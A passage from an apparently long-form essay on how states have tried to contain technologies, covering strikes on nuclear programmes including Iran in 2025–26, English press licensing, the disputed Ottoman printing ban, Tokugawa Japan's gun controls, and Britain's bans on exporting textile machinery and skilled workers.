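States have also tried to stop each other's programmes by force. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They define an attack as state-sanctioned force against facilities linked to a weapons programme, meant to delay development of a bomb. Some cases fit that definition loosely. For example, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power station several times in the 1980s, but Fuhrmann describes those raids as part of a wider campaign against economic targets. The list, when extended to 2007, includes 16 attacks.

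Fuhrmann and Kreps found statistically that a state is more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or to consider it, if the two have fought violently before, if the country building the bomb is highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverge. The coefficient on earlier violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the association is unlikely to be chance. Fox and colleagues reran the data and code in 2020 and got the same figure. This rules out a calculation error, but not a mistake in judging which discussions amounted to serious consideration of an attack. Sobek, Foster and Robison also found that, across countries, nuclear weapons programmes raise the risk of armed conflict before they are finished.

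Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back, but such fears seem to have mattered in individual cases. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and fear of condemnation was one reason for India's restraint in those years. President George W. Bush thought bombing Syria's reactor in 2007 would be easy for the air force but refused because of the likely political reaction. Israel bombed it instead. A factor can decide one case and still be hard to detect across all of them because there are so few attacks to study.

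The table adds the recent attacks on Iran to the main cases in Fuhrmann's survey.

| Programme | What other states did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Allied forces attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Germany lost the war without a bomb |
| Iraq | Iran, Israel, the United States and Britain attacked it at various times, 1980–98 | UN inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 war |
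| Syria | Israel bombed its reactor, 2007 | No bomb |
| Iran | Iraq bombed Bushehr in the 1980s; Israel and the United States struck other sites in 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb, but nobody can account for its enriched uranium |
| China | The United States considered an attack, early 1960s | First test in 1964 |
| Israel | Egypt planned an attack, 1967 | Built a bomb the same year |
| South Africa | The Soviet Union sought American help for an attack, 1970s | Built six bombs, later dismantled |
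| Pakistan | India considered attacks, 1982–87 | Built the bomb |
| North Korea | The United States considered an attack, 1994 | First test in 2006 |

No nuclear programme that rivals bombed has yet produced a weapon, while every programme they considered bombing but left alone did. Attackers tend to choose easy targets, so this record does not show that force works. Iraq's programme in 1981 and Syria's in 2007 each depended on one main facility and were nowhere near producing a bomb, whereas Washington decided against attacking China and North Korea partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe.

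The delays were also modest. The November 1943 air raid on Norway's heavy-water plant set production back by a few months, although Germany's programme depended on that single source. Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 led France to stop helping Iraq, but by 1991 Iraq had a covert programme. American bombers missed parts of it because they didn't know where to look. The programme ended only after Iraq was defeated in war and inspectors were on the ground.

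### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran and thought an attack less likely than the press was suggesting. Israel had made the only two peacetime strikes they counted, on Iraq and Syria, and had earlier fought wars against both countries but never against Iran. They also doubted that an attack would work, because Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have secret ones, and had trained people who could rebuild it.

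Their prediction held for thirteen years. The condition behind it changed in 2024, when Iran and Israel fired missiles at each other's territory. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined in, hitting nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan during a twelve-day war. President Trump declared the programme "obliterated". Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei in the opening strikes and hitting nuclear sites once more. The heaviest fighting wound down in April. By mid-November there was still no agreement to limit Iran's nuclear work, and Trump had suggested that he didn't need one, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

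The strikes seem to have stopped work at the plants they damaged. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council on 28 October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of them. But destroying a plant may not destroy the uranium it has already enriched. The IAEA estimates that Iran's most highly enriched uranium, if enriched further, would be enough for up to ten weapons. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports both Grossi's statement and the estimate.

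The usual figure for that stock is 440.9 kilograms, enriched to 60%. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is an estimate for 13 June 2025, and that nobody outside Iran knows how much exists now or where it is. A weapon needs about 90%, so by reaching 60% Iran had already done most of the enrichment work. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that the limit under the defunct 2015 agreement was 3.67%. Inspectors have also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the attack prevented it.

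Before the war, inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily. Since then they have visited the Bushehr power station but none of the bombed sites, and Iran says they must wait until the war is over for good and Iran's conditions are met. The strikes damaged the programme but left the attackers knowing less about it. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what has happened to the uranium, and the IAEA cannot rule out that it has been diverted. This is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran denies that it wants one, but it means nobody can yet call the strikes a lasting success.

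### Why so few states built the bomb

The scarcity of fissile material is a large part of why few states have nuclear weapons. A government can know exactly how a bomb works and still spend years trying to get the plutonium or enriched uranium. Congress and the treaty's negotiators could therefore concentrate on a few materials and kinds of plant. Scarcity slows every programme, but it can't be the main reason that Japan, Germany and Sweden have no bomb, because North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, has one.

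Large plants are also hard to hide, which gives other governments time to bargain, threaten or attack. But Iraq hid much of its programme, and Iran kept an enrichment plant near Qom secret until 2009. Detecting a programme also does not stop it unless another government is willing to act, as the cases of China and Pakistan show.

The superpowers' shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons probably did more to limit it. In the 1960s, they could between them reassure or intimidate most of the industrial countries able to build a bomb. This explains well why West Germany, Japan and Poland didn't build one. It doesn't explain why neutral Sweden, which neither alliance protected, didn't either, or why Britain and France built bombs despite American protection.

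Robichaud suspects that norms matter even more. The treaty has 191 parties, and whole regions, beginning with Latin America in 1967, have declared themselves free of nuclear weapons. But a government that does not need a bomb gives up nothing by condemning bombs, so the norm may partly result from restraint rather than cause it. The norm did not stop Israel, Pakistan or North Korea from building bombs. It may have worked best on undecided governments, because each could be more confident that its neighbours were not building them either.

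Nuclear weapons may also be less useful than people expected in 1945. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at forcing an adversary to give way. If nuclear weapons mostly deter attack, a country that feels safe gains little from having them.

The role of luck is harder to assess. India planned a raid on Kahuta that could have started a war, but cancelled it. Robichaud thinks Iran might already have a bomb if it had been more patient. If one more state, such as Japan, had acquired nuclear weapons in the 1970s, several of its neighbours might have followed.

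The pattern has more than one cause, and some explanations support the containment claim better than others. Other states have contained a government that drops its programme because suppliers refuse to sell and it fears sanctions, but not one that never wanted a bomb. Robichaud thinks most countries weighed the benefits against the drawbacks and chose to go without. Since containment increased the drawbacks and alliances reduced the benefits, containment explains part of the pattern, but probably a smaller part than the contrast between nine states and twenty-five suggests.

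### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the state try to contain it?** Yes. The United States did so at home almost at once, and later worked with the Soviet Union to stop other countries, although both also helped civilian nuclear technology to spread.
2. **Did it control its own population?** Yes, and more completely than most laws ever manage. It began with the rare advantage of already owning nearly everything it wanted to control.
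3. **Did it deny the technology to rivals?** Not to the rivals it feared most. The Soviet Union, China and North Korea all built the bomb. Denial worked better against Iraq, Syria and Libya, and against allies who could accept protection instead.
4. **How long did the result last?** The state monopoly on weapons at home has lasted eighty years, and the American monopoly among states lasted four. The limit on wider spread has held for about half a century since India's test, with three new nuclear states in that time and Iran unresolved.

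## Printing presses and firearms in early modern states

Between about 1450 and 1850, rulers had to deal with printing presses and handguns that craftsmen built and merchants sold, whereas the US government already owned the atomic bomb when Congress passed laws to control it. A press let a dissident reach thousands of readers, and a gun let a peasant with little training kill a trained warrior. England and the Ottoman Empire faced strong rivals on their borders when these inventions arrived. Japan restricted guns during two centuries of peace and near-isolation. Comparing the three gives a rough test of the prediction that foreign threats make a ruler less willing to block a technology.

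### How England licensed its presses

William Caxton set up England's first press in 1476, and the Crown mostly welcomed the trade for fifty years, until the Reformation. In 1526 a printer in the German city of Worms produced William Tyndale's English New Testament, which the English bishops had not approved, and merchants smuggled copies into England. In 1530 Henry VIII forbade printers to issue new English books on scripture until a bishop had examined them. In 1538 he extended the rule to all books in English, with his privy councillors or other appointees as examiners. His ministers also used printing for propaganda against the Pope and told every parish to buy an English Bible.

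The Crown had few officials who could enforce such a rule. In 1557 Mary I and her husband Philip gave a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. Only its members and people with a royal patent could print, and its officers could search print shops and destroy illegal books. Members who entered a title in the company's register got the sole right to publish it. Unlicensed printers competed with members, so the company had its own reasons to pursue them. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) lists the Stationers among the groups that resisted the new technology, alongside the scribes of Paris, who delayed it for twenty years. But the Stationers made their living from printing and resisted its use by outsiders.

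To publish legally, an author or bookseller first took the manuscript to a licenser, often a bishop's chaplain, who could demand cuts before signing it. The bookseller then paid a small fee at Stationers' Hall to have the title entered in the register, and printing could begin.

The Court of Star Chamber, made up of privy councillors and judges, added limits on equipment. Its decree of 1586 confined presses to London, apart from one each in Oxford and Cambridge, and halted new ones until the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London agreed there was room. A decree of 1637 allowed about twenty master printers in London and only four makers of type. Both decrees relied on a chokepoint, a scarce input or small set of firms that a technology depends on and where a state can act. Presses were heavy and noisy and type was difficult to make, so officials could count the presses even though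 they could not read every book.

These limits did not apply to presses abroad. Catholic opponents of Elizabeth I printed at Antwerp, Louvain and Douai, and Puritan opponents of the bishops printed in the Netherlands. English customs officers could search bales of cloth for smuggled books but couldn't close the foreign presses that printed them.

Printers inside England could also hide for a while. In 1588 and 1589 a small group of Puritans, writing as Martin Marprelate, published seven tracts mocking the bishops and moved their press by cart between country houses. The Earl of Derby's men seized it near Manchester after about ten months, but the group finished its last tract on another press. Still, the controls deterred many people. Coşgel and colleagues cite the historian Harold Love's finding that subversive English texts circulated mainly in handwritten copies long after printing arrived.

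### Why Parliament let licensing go

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, during its quarrel with Charles I, and licensing collapsed. Between 1640 and 1661 one London bookseller, George Thomason, collected some 22,000 pamphlets, newsbooks and other items. The speed of the change suggests that licensing had held back a lot of printing, though a civil war would have produced many pamphlets under any rules. Parliament disliked what was being printed and brought licensing back in 1643. John Milton attacked that decision the next year in *Areopagitica*, which he published without a licence.

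After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 put most of the 1637 rules into a statute. Roger L'Estrange, Charles II's Surveyor of the Press, raided the printer John Twyn's shop at night in 1663 and found sheets of a book defending the people's right to kill a tyrant. Twyn was executed the following year. Even so, London continued to have more than the permitted twenty printing houses.

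The Act was temporary and lapsed unless Parliament renewed it. It expired in 1679 during a crisis over whether the king's Catholic brother should inherit the throne. Parliament revived it in 1685 and renewed it briefly in 1693. In 1695 the House of Commons refused another renewal and sent the Lords eighteen reasons, which drew on arguments by the philosopher John Locke.

Most of the Commons' objections to the Licensing Act were practical, and it made no general case for a free press. The Stationers' monopoly made books expensive, customs rules delayed imports until they spoiled, licensers could charge what they liked, and officers could search private houses with little justification. The Act also banned "offensive" books without defining them. Party rivalry mattered too, because Whigs and Tories each feared a licenser from the other side. In 1693 the Commons had the licenser Edmund Bohun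 dismissed for approving a pamphlet that claimed William and Mary ruled by conquest.

Many members of Parliament expected a better licensing law to follow, but every later bill failed. The government no longer had control before publication, but it could still prosecute authors and printers for treason or seditious libel, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers. Printers soon opened shops in provincial towns, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702.

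### The Ottoman ban that nobody has found

The Ottoman sultan Bayezid II is usually said to have banned printing in Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, in 1485. His son Selim I supposedly renewed the ban in 1515, with death as the penalty. On this account, Muslims in the empire had no press until İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert from Hungary, obtained permission in the 1720s.

No historian has produced either edict. Coşgel and colleagues report that a writer named Mystakidis mentioned one in a Turkish historical journal in 1911. Five years later, Efdaleddin Bey replied in the same journal that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so Mystakidis could not have seen it. Most later historians still repeated the claim.

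In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz argues that the story of sultans banning print began as a rumour in early modern Europe, that Ottomans adopted it in the nineteenth century, and that historians made it standard in the twentieth. She says that Europeans wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not print, and that this explanation supported their sense of Ottoman inadequacy (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023). She also objects to asking why the Ottomans failed to print, because anyone who asks this assumes that print would have transformed their society.

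*Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse 2009) reproduces one of these European reports, by the sixteenth-century Habsburg ambassador Ogier Ghiselin de Busbecq. Busbecq claimed that the Turks refused to print because their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed, and refused public clocks because clocks would weaken the authority of the muezzins, who call people to prayer. The passage describes reluctance and mentions no edict.

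Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edicts are doubtful but still think the sultans restricted printing severely. When Müteferrika petitioned for permission to print, the sultan replied that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. The only surviving printed books in Arabic script in the empire from before the eighteenth century came from abroad. Lack of skill can't explain this, since Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal set up a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians opened one in the 1560s, on condition that they did not print in Arabic characters.

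This is decent evidence that a Muslim printer needed the sultan's permission, but weak evidence for a standing ban, because few people may have wanted to print in Turkish. Coşgel and colleagues mention in a footnote that Christians in Aleppo were printing in Arabic by 1706, twenty years before Müteferrika received permission. Any ban on Arabic type had either lapsed by then or never covered them.

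### A ruler who depends on preachers

Coşgel and colleagues explain why the sultans might have benefited from restricting printing, if they did restrict it. Their theory resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect, except that the ruler fears losing tax revenue rather than office. A ruler collects more tax when his subjects think he has a right to it. Ottoman religious scholars taught people that the sultan had this right, both in sermons and in schools where students learned texts aloud from a teacher. Cheap books would have let people learn without the scholars, who would then have been less able to persuade them to accept the sultan's taxes.

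In the model, θ measures how productively people may use the technology. It equals 1 if the ruler suppresses it and θ* if he leaves people free. Output grows in proportion to θ, while the share of output that the ruler can collect changes with e^(γθ). A negative γ means that the technology undermines his legitimacy. His revenue is therefore proportional to θe^(γθ), which gives three cases:

- If γ is above −1/θ*, he allows the technology freely.
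- If γ is between −1 and −1/θ*, he allows it up to θ = −1/γ and forbids the rest.
- If γ is below −1, he suppresses it.

The table uses invented numbers in which free use would double output (θ* = 2). Revenue without the press is 100.

| Effect on legitimacy | Revenue with limited use (θ = 1.25) | Revenue with free use (θ = 2) | Ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (γ = −0.3) | 116 | 148 | Free use |
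| Serious (γ = −0.8) | 102 | 90 | Limited use |
| Severe (γ = −1.2) | 93 | 60 | Suppression |

England belongs in the middle row because its rulers wanted the trade and propaganda that printing offered but not the heresy it could spread. Coşgel and colleagues place the sultans in or near the bottom row. They argue that European kings had relied less on the Church since the thirteenth century, when royal power grew and universities ended the monasteries' control of book production. Enforcement was also easier in the Ottoman Empire. Officials could recognise a forbidden typeface at a glance, whereas a European licenser had to read the text, and a printer he turned away could move to a neighbouring state.

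Coşgel and colleagues also have to explain why the sultan eventually allowed printing. They point to the declining reputation of the religious scholars, whose top posts had become nearly hereditary. Half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839 came from eleven families. Meanwhile, local notables had become another source of support for the sultan. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has measured γ, and a historian who knows when printing arrived can easily find some earlier decline in the scholars' standing.

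Events after 1727 are also hard to reconcile with the theory that the sultan was holding back a large expansion of printing. Müteferrika could not print religious books, and a committee of scholars checked his texts. He and his successors published 33 books by the end of the century. The state lifted the ban on Islamic subjects in 1802, but only 60 of the 278 books that six new presses published in the decade after 1831 were on religion. Restrictions on religious titles therefore can't account for most of the difference in output. Printers also had few potential readers, since historians usually put Ottoman literacy around 1800 at 2 or 3 percent. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the nineteenth century, although the sultan's edict of 1727 had listed as many as ten benefits of the press.

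The Ottomans treated guns differently from printing presses. They encountered firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them. By the middle of the sixteenth century, most Janissaries carried a gun. In the model, γ is positive for guns because they helped soldiers win territory and collect taxes. The contrast with presses is evidence against the idea that the Ottomans were simply hostile to new inventions.

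### Perrin's story about Japan

Portuguese travellers brought a new kind of matchlock gun to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were copying it within two years. About 30 percent of the Japanese troops who invaded Korea in the 1590s carried guns. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the last major struggle for control of the country and founded a military government, the shogunate, in 1603. His family held power until 1867.

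Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, wrote in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two hundred years after 1637 and went back to the sword. As Kirkus Reviews (1979) summarised his account, they in effect abolished guns without ever formally banning them. Perrin attributed much of this to the tastes and pride of the samurai warrior class, which disliked a weapon that let peasants kill their social superiors. He took this as proof that people can control technology, an appealing idea in the nuclear age. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, *a giant step back* (1979) doubted that a closed feudal country in a long peace could prove so much.

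Historians of Japan have since rejected Perrin's central claim. Enomoto (2018) summarises their work, most of it in Japanese, in *Giving Up the Gun?* and complains that writers in English still repeat Perrin. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over swords, bows, spears and guns in 1588, but his officials mainly collected blades. In Kaga province they took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, and recorded no guns.

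Peasants often had more guns than the warriors who ruled them. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they held over 1,000, compared with the warriors' 200. In one group of mountain villages, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After the Shimabara rising of 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his domain, but his replacement gave them back in 1639. The rising was the last big war before the peace, and the point at which Perrin thought guns disappeared.

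In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, Howell (2009) found that villagers in the hinterland of Edo, now Tokyo, regarded guns for most of the period as farm tools for frightening or killing the boar and deer that ate their crops. Guns clearly became weapons again only from the 1840s, when villagers feared gangs of landless men and masterless samurai. A common estimate puts 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation, but it is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be far higher.

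The samurai accepted guns. Eight schools of marksmanship produced 72 instructional scrolls between 1608 and 1621. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) shows how the warrior elite used guns in public ceremony. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) argues that the same object could be a tool or a mark of rank, depending on its owner.

### Abandonment, licensing or peace

One of the two groups the shogunate had to worry about was the regional lords, or daimyo, who had private armies. Some of them had fought against Ieyasu. In 1607 he made Nagahama the only authorised centre of gun and powder production, and its smiths needed approval from Edo for every sale. He later paid them a stipend whether they made guns or not, so that they wouldn't sell in secret. Astroth, quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, concludes that the shogunate itself no longer needed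 new guns once the lords could not get any.

The controls did not fully contain gun production. According to Japan's land and transport ministry (MLIT), the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then ran a hidden gun works until the nineteenth century. Gunsmiths at the port of Sakai also stayed busy for decades.

The government licensed guns for peasants around Edo from 1657 and across the country by the late 1680s. A villager could have a gun for hunting or scaring animals, and occasionally for self-defence. Hunters owned their guns, while farmers borrowed theirs from the lord by the season or the year, with a wooden tag as the licence. Village leaders decided who was fit to have one, and in one recorded case refused a man they judged selfish. Villages still bought unregistered guns because the official process was slow. When inspectors searched in the late 1830s,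 they found hidden guns in 498 villages around Edo, and mostly registered them instead of punishing the owners.

It is therefore inaccurate to say that Japan abandoned guns. Peace explains part of what happened, since lords with no wars to fight bought few guns and nobody had much reason to improve the matchlock. But peace alone does not explain the timing well. Sakai's smiths made 3,883 guns in 1653, half a century after the civil wars, and production did not fall to 500 a year or less until around 1700, after the shogunate had tightened its rules. Those rules also helped keep the peace by making it harder for lords to rearm.

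The rules were closest to licensing by status. Warriors could carry guns as weapons, and commoners could have them as tools. The limit on how guns were used held most firmly. Peasants who marched against a lord might fire guns as signals, but they rarely aimed at people, and lords generally did not shoot at the peasants. Enomoto reports that historians see this as an informal bargain, backed by harsh punishment. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water.

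### Answers to the four questions

| | English presses | Ottoman presses | Japanese guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the state try to contain it?** | Yes, from 1530, while using presses for its own propaganda | Probably, for Muslims who wanted to print in Turkish, though no edict of prohibition survives | Yes, by limiting who could make, own and use guns |
| **Did it control its own population?** | Partly. It kept the number of legal presses low but could not stop secret or imported books | Apparently, though low demand may have done much of the work | Mostly. Villagers and some lords hid guns, but hardly anyone used them against the state |
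| **Did it deny the technology to rivals?** | No. Presses in rival countries supplied the banned books | No. European states had it first | No. It did not try, and foreign gunmakers moved ahead |
| **How long did the result last?** | About 165 years, with gaps in the early 1640s and from 1679 to 1685 | Unknown, because nobody can date the start. At most about 240 years | About 250 years |

### What competition changed

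England and the Ottoman Empire both had dangerous neighbours and armed their soldiers with guns, but they differed over the printing press. This suggests that a foreign threat pushes rulers to adopt technologies that will help them in the next war, and does much less to make them adopt ones that strengthen a country slowly. A sultan who fell behind in artillery could lose a city within the year, but no such loss could be traced to a lack of printed books.

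Outside pressure may still have helped Müteferrika. He got permission to print nine years after the empire ceded Belgrade to Austria, and he later printed his own book urging the sultan to learn from European armies. Coşgel and colleagues look almost entirely at changes inside the empire, and probably give too little weight to its military defeats. The link is harder to find in England. Parliament let press licensing lapse during a war with France, but its members argued about monopoly, customs and party advantage.

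Competition between states also let banned producers work from abroad. In England, this mattered more than any fear of falling behind. Henry VIII and Elizabeth I badly wanted to stop certain books, but failed largely because they couldn't reach printers overseas. A foreign supply has little effect by itself, though. In 1588 the Ottoman sultan let two Italian merchants import books, and printed Arabic texts came in from Europe, but no large market developed.

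The shogunate faced neither pressure for most of its history. No foreign enemy threatened it, and it limited overseas trade to a few supervised channels. This isolation made containment easier for Japan's rulers, but it did not make them want much more of it. They licensed guns instead of trying to remove them altogether, because farmers needed them and lords expected to display them. They also let a large commercial book trade grow, under guilds of publishers who checked their members' work much as the Stationers did.

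The three states differed in religion, script, literacy and much else, so the change within Japan is better evidence than the contrast between countries. After American warships arrived in 1853, the shogunate needed modern weapons quickly and could not afford to buy them all itself. It had to let the domains rearm, knowing that some might become too strong to control. In 1868 two of them, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the armies that ended the Tokugawa regime.

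## Britain's ban on exporting machinery and skilled workers

Britain's rulers in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries wanted as much textile machinery as possible at home. Parliament paid Edmund Cartwright £10,000 in 1809 for inventing a power loom and Samuel Crompton £5,000 in 1812 for the mule, a machine that spun fine yarn on many spindles at once. In 1812 it also made breaking stocking frames (knitting machines) a capital crime. But for more than a century it also tried to stop foreigners from getting such machines or the people who understood them. The theories set out earlier predict that a country with strong rivals will do both, and Britain was at war with France for nearly half the years between 1689 and 1815.

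### What the laws prohibited

Parliament began by banning the export of stocking frames in 1696. In 1719, after French agents had recruited British watchmakers and ironworkers, it banned skilled workers from leaving to practise their trades abroad. An artisan already overseas who ignored an official warning to come home within six months could lose his property in Britain and his rights as a subject.

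Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws against exporting machinery or recruiting skilled workers to go abroad between 1695 and 1799. From 1749 it was a crime to recruit workers from any British manufacturing industry for work abroad. In 1774, as factories began to spin cotton by machine, Parliament banned the export of equipment for making cotton and linen, and it later extended the ban to models and plans. Laws of 1785 and 1786 covered metalworking, glass, pottery, paper and leather.

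Recruiting a worker to go abroad carried twelve months in prison and a fine of £500, which was many years' wages for a craftsman. Exporting textile tools carried a fine of £200 and the loss of the goods. Parliament exempted some cards, which were simple wire brushes for combing fibres, because making them for export gave people work.

The Board of Trade and the Privy Council ran the policy, customs officers searched ships, and diplomats looked for offenders abroad. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) used official records from 1780 to 1843 and found that the officials were ingenious but that the policy became steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. The blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, which summarises Jeremy's article, describes a consul in Philadelphia who took his reports to a British ship in person so that American merchants couldn't intercept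 them, but Britain had few consuls as energetic as him.

At the ports, officials relied partly on emigrants' oaths. Samuel Mearbeck, who had taken his cutlery tools to Boston, told his mother in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he swore falsely to leave Britain. They laughed when he answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, that an oath belongs to the man who imposes it.

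### Slater, and machines that nobody could work

Samuel Slater served his apprenticeship in the Derbyshire cotton mill of Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water frame spun cotton by water power. According to Jeremy, Slater decided to emigrate after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a reward to a machine builder. He memorised the machinery and told nobody of his plan until he posted a letter to his mother just before sailing on 13 September 1789. The ship's list described him as a farm labourer (*Technology Transfer*, American Heritage).

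The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown and his partners already had machines based on Arkwright's design but, as the New England Historical Society recounts, couldn't get them to work. Slater joined them and had water frames spinning by the end of 1790. In Philadelphia in 1783, a spinning mule had arrived from England and the local machine builder had failed to assemble it. In these years a skilled worker who brought no machine was worth more abroad than a machine nobody there could assemble or run, and customs officers had no way to search for what he had memorized.

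Foreign governments sought both Britain's machines and its skilled workers. John Holker, a Manchester-born Catholic who supported the exiled Stuart kings, spent decades recruiting English workers and collecting samples and tools for the French government. Later French recruiters visited English workshops, probably at meal times or closing time, and offered high wages. Some French employers then sent these workers back to fetch the latest machines and recruit more colleagues. *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence* (Juhász and Steinwender, 2023) finds that governments from Bourbon France to Meiji Japan smuggled British blueprints and machines and hired British engineers.

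By the 1820s it was less clear what foreigners needed in order to copy British machines. The London engineer Henry Maudslay told a parliamentary committee in 1824 that the French needed only drawings from encyclopaedias. Manchester manufacturers replied that even a scale model was not enough, and that a copyist needed a full-sized machine. Jeremy thinks Maudslay judged foreign engineers by his own abilities and so overrated them, at least until they acquired precision metal-cutting tools like those he had developed.

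### How smugglers beat the customs

Machines could be shipped in parts, and a customs officer who found a crate of rollers and gears could not easily tell what they belonged to. Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the record of a Commons debate in February 1841, describes a man who shipped 500 banned blades for finishing woollen cloth as "chaff cutters", a farm tool. Another exporter, refused a licence, told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave within 24 hours anyway.

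William Gladstone, then in charge of the Board of Trade, told the Commons in August 1843 that seizures did exporters little harm. Officers usually caught only some of a machine's parts, he said, and these were worthless to anyone without the rest, so the owners bought them back for a nominal sum and exported them (Hansard).

The machine makers estimated that smuggling added 40 to 50 percent to the price of a bulky machine, 10 to 25 percent to the price of a small one, and an average of 25 percent across everything in a cotton mill. For a foreign mill owner, the ban therefore worked much like an export tax of about 25 percent, with the money going to smugglers. Nobody knew how much machinery was smuggled. Joseph Brotherton, the MP for Salford, said that £500,000 worth had left legally in the past year and assumed that smugglers had taken out twice as much, but he gave no basis for that assumption.

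### Licences after 1824

A select committee under the radical MP Joseph Hume reported in May 1824 that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined artisan from leaving (Hansard). The committee also thought it unjust to hold workers in the country while others could leave with their capital. Parliament repealed the limits on emigration that year.

The ban on machinery survived, but officials could now license exports that seemed harmless to British manufacturers. William Huskisson, then at the Board of Trade, allowed the export of bulky machines containing a lot of metal and tried to block light, ingenious ones. James Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, understood that in practice the Board approved any machine driven by a screw an inch and a half thick.

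By 1841 Britain allowed steam engines and most tools to be exported freely. It required a licence for machines that prepared fibres for spinning, and still banned the export of machines for the later stages of textile production. The permitted tools included lathes and planing machines up to thirty feet long, which foreign workshops could use to build the banned machines. Tennent compared this to giving foreigners the tree while refusing them the fruit. On a visit to a new machine works in Hamburg, he had found an English director and English workmen using English tools, iron and coal.

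### Machine makers against machine users

The ban divided textile manufacturers, who wanted to keep the best machines to themselves, from machine makers, who wanted to sell to everyone. The nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage wrote that it sacrificed the makers' interests out of fear of foreign competition (*On the Exportation of Machinery*, reprinted 2023). The makers argued that it also drove their workers abroad. In 1826 Manchester firms said that they had foreign orders worth £20,000 they could not fill, and that foreign agents in the town were hiring their idle workmen to build the same machines in France (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*).

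The manufacturers gradually stopped resisting repeal. In 1825 a petition from Nottingham, a centre of lace and stocking making, warned that lifting the ban would do great harm. By 1841 Thomas Ashton, a leading cotton manufacturer, said he did not fear repeal, and James Marshall, a Leeds flax spinner, thought it would benefit his trade, according to The Spectator's *Export of Machinery*. A second select committee recommended complete repeal that June. It first chose this over a vaguer proposal by six votes to five. John Heathcoat, a lace manufacturer, then moved against immediate repeal, but no other member voted for his motion.

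Both committees relied on customs officers who had been calling the law unenforceable since 1824. Charles Hindley, who represented the cotton town of Ashton, disagreed. He told the Commons in 1843 that the government could require machine makers to submit regular lists of what they built, since their workmen and neighbours always knew when a machine was for export. This would have moved enforcement from the ports to the workshops, where large machines were harder to disguise. Parliament never tried it, so the committees showed only that customs officers could not enforce the ban. Hindley said he would accept repeal if the government also dropped the Corn Laws, which raised his constituents' food prices by taxing imported grain.

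Parliament ended the ban in 1843, but not through Gladstone's bill. In August, The Spectator reported that the Commons had dropped the bill before its third reading so that its provisions could go into another measure. One of Gladstone's arguments was that Britain could hardly ask other countries to lower their tariffs while it refused to sell them machines.

### Whether delay was worth having

Even a poorly enforced ban can delay foreign competitors. Tennent argued this in 1841, although he thought the existing law had failed and wanted an inquiry. He said continental workshops still made worse machines at a higher cost. Even if they were certain to catch up, Britain would give up a "temporary advantage" by selling them British machines. A manufacturer who can undercut his rivals for ten years keeps the profits from those years and can spend some of them on the next improvement. American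 controls on AI chips rest partly on the same reasoning.

The dates when machines reached America suggest roughly how much time Britain gained. James Hargreaves patented the spinning jenny, a fairly simple wooden machine, in 1770. Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774, and British officials recorded him in their register of emigrants. By March 1775 he was petitioning the Pennsylvania assembly about the jenny he had built. The more complicated water frame, which Arkwright patented in 1769, took 21 years to reach Rhode Island in working order.

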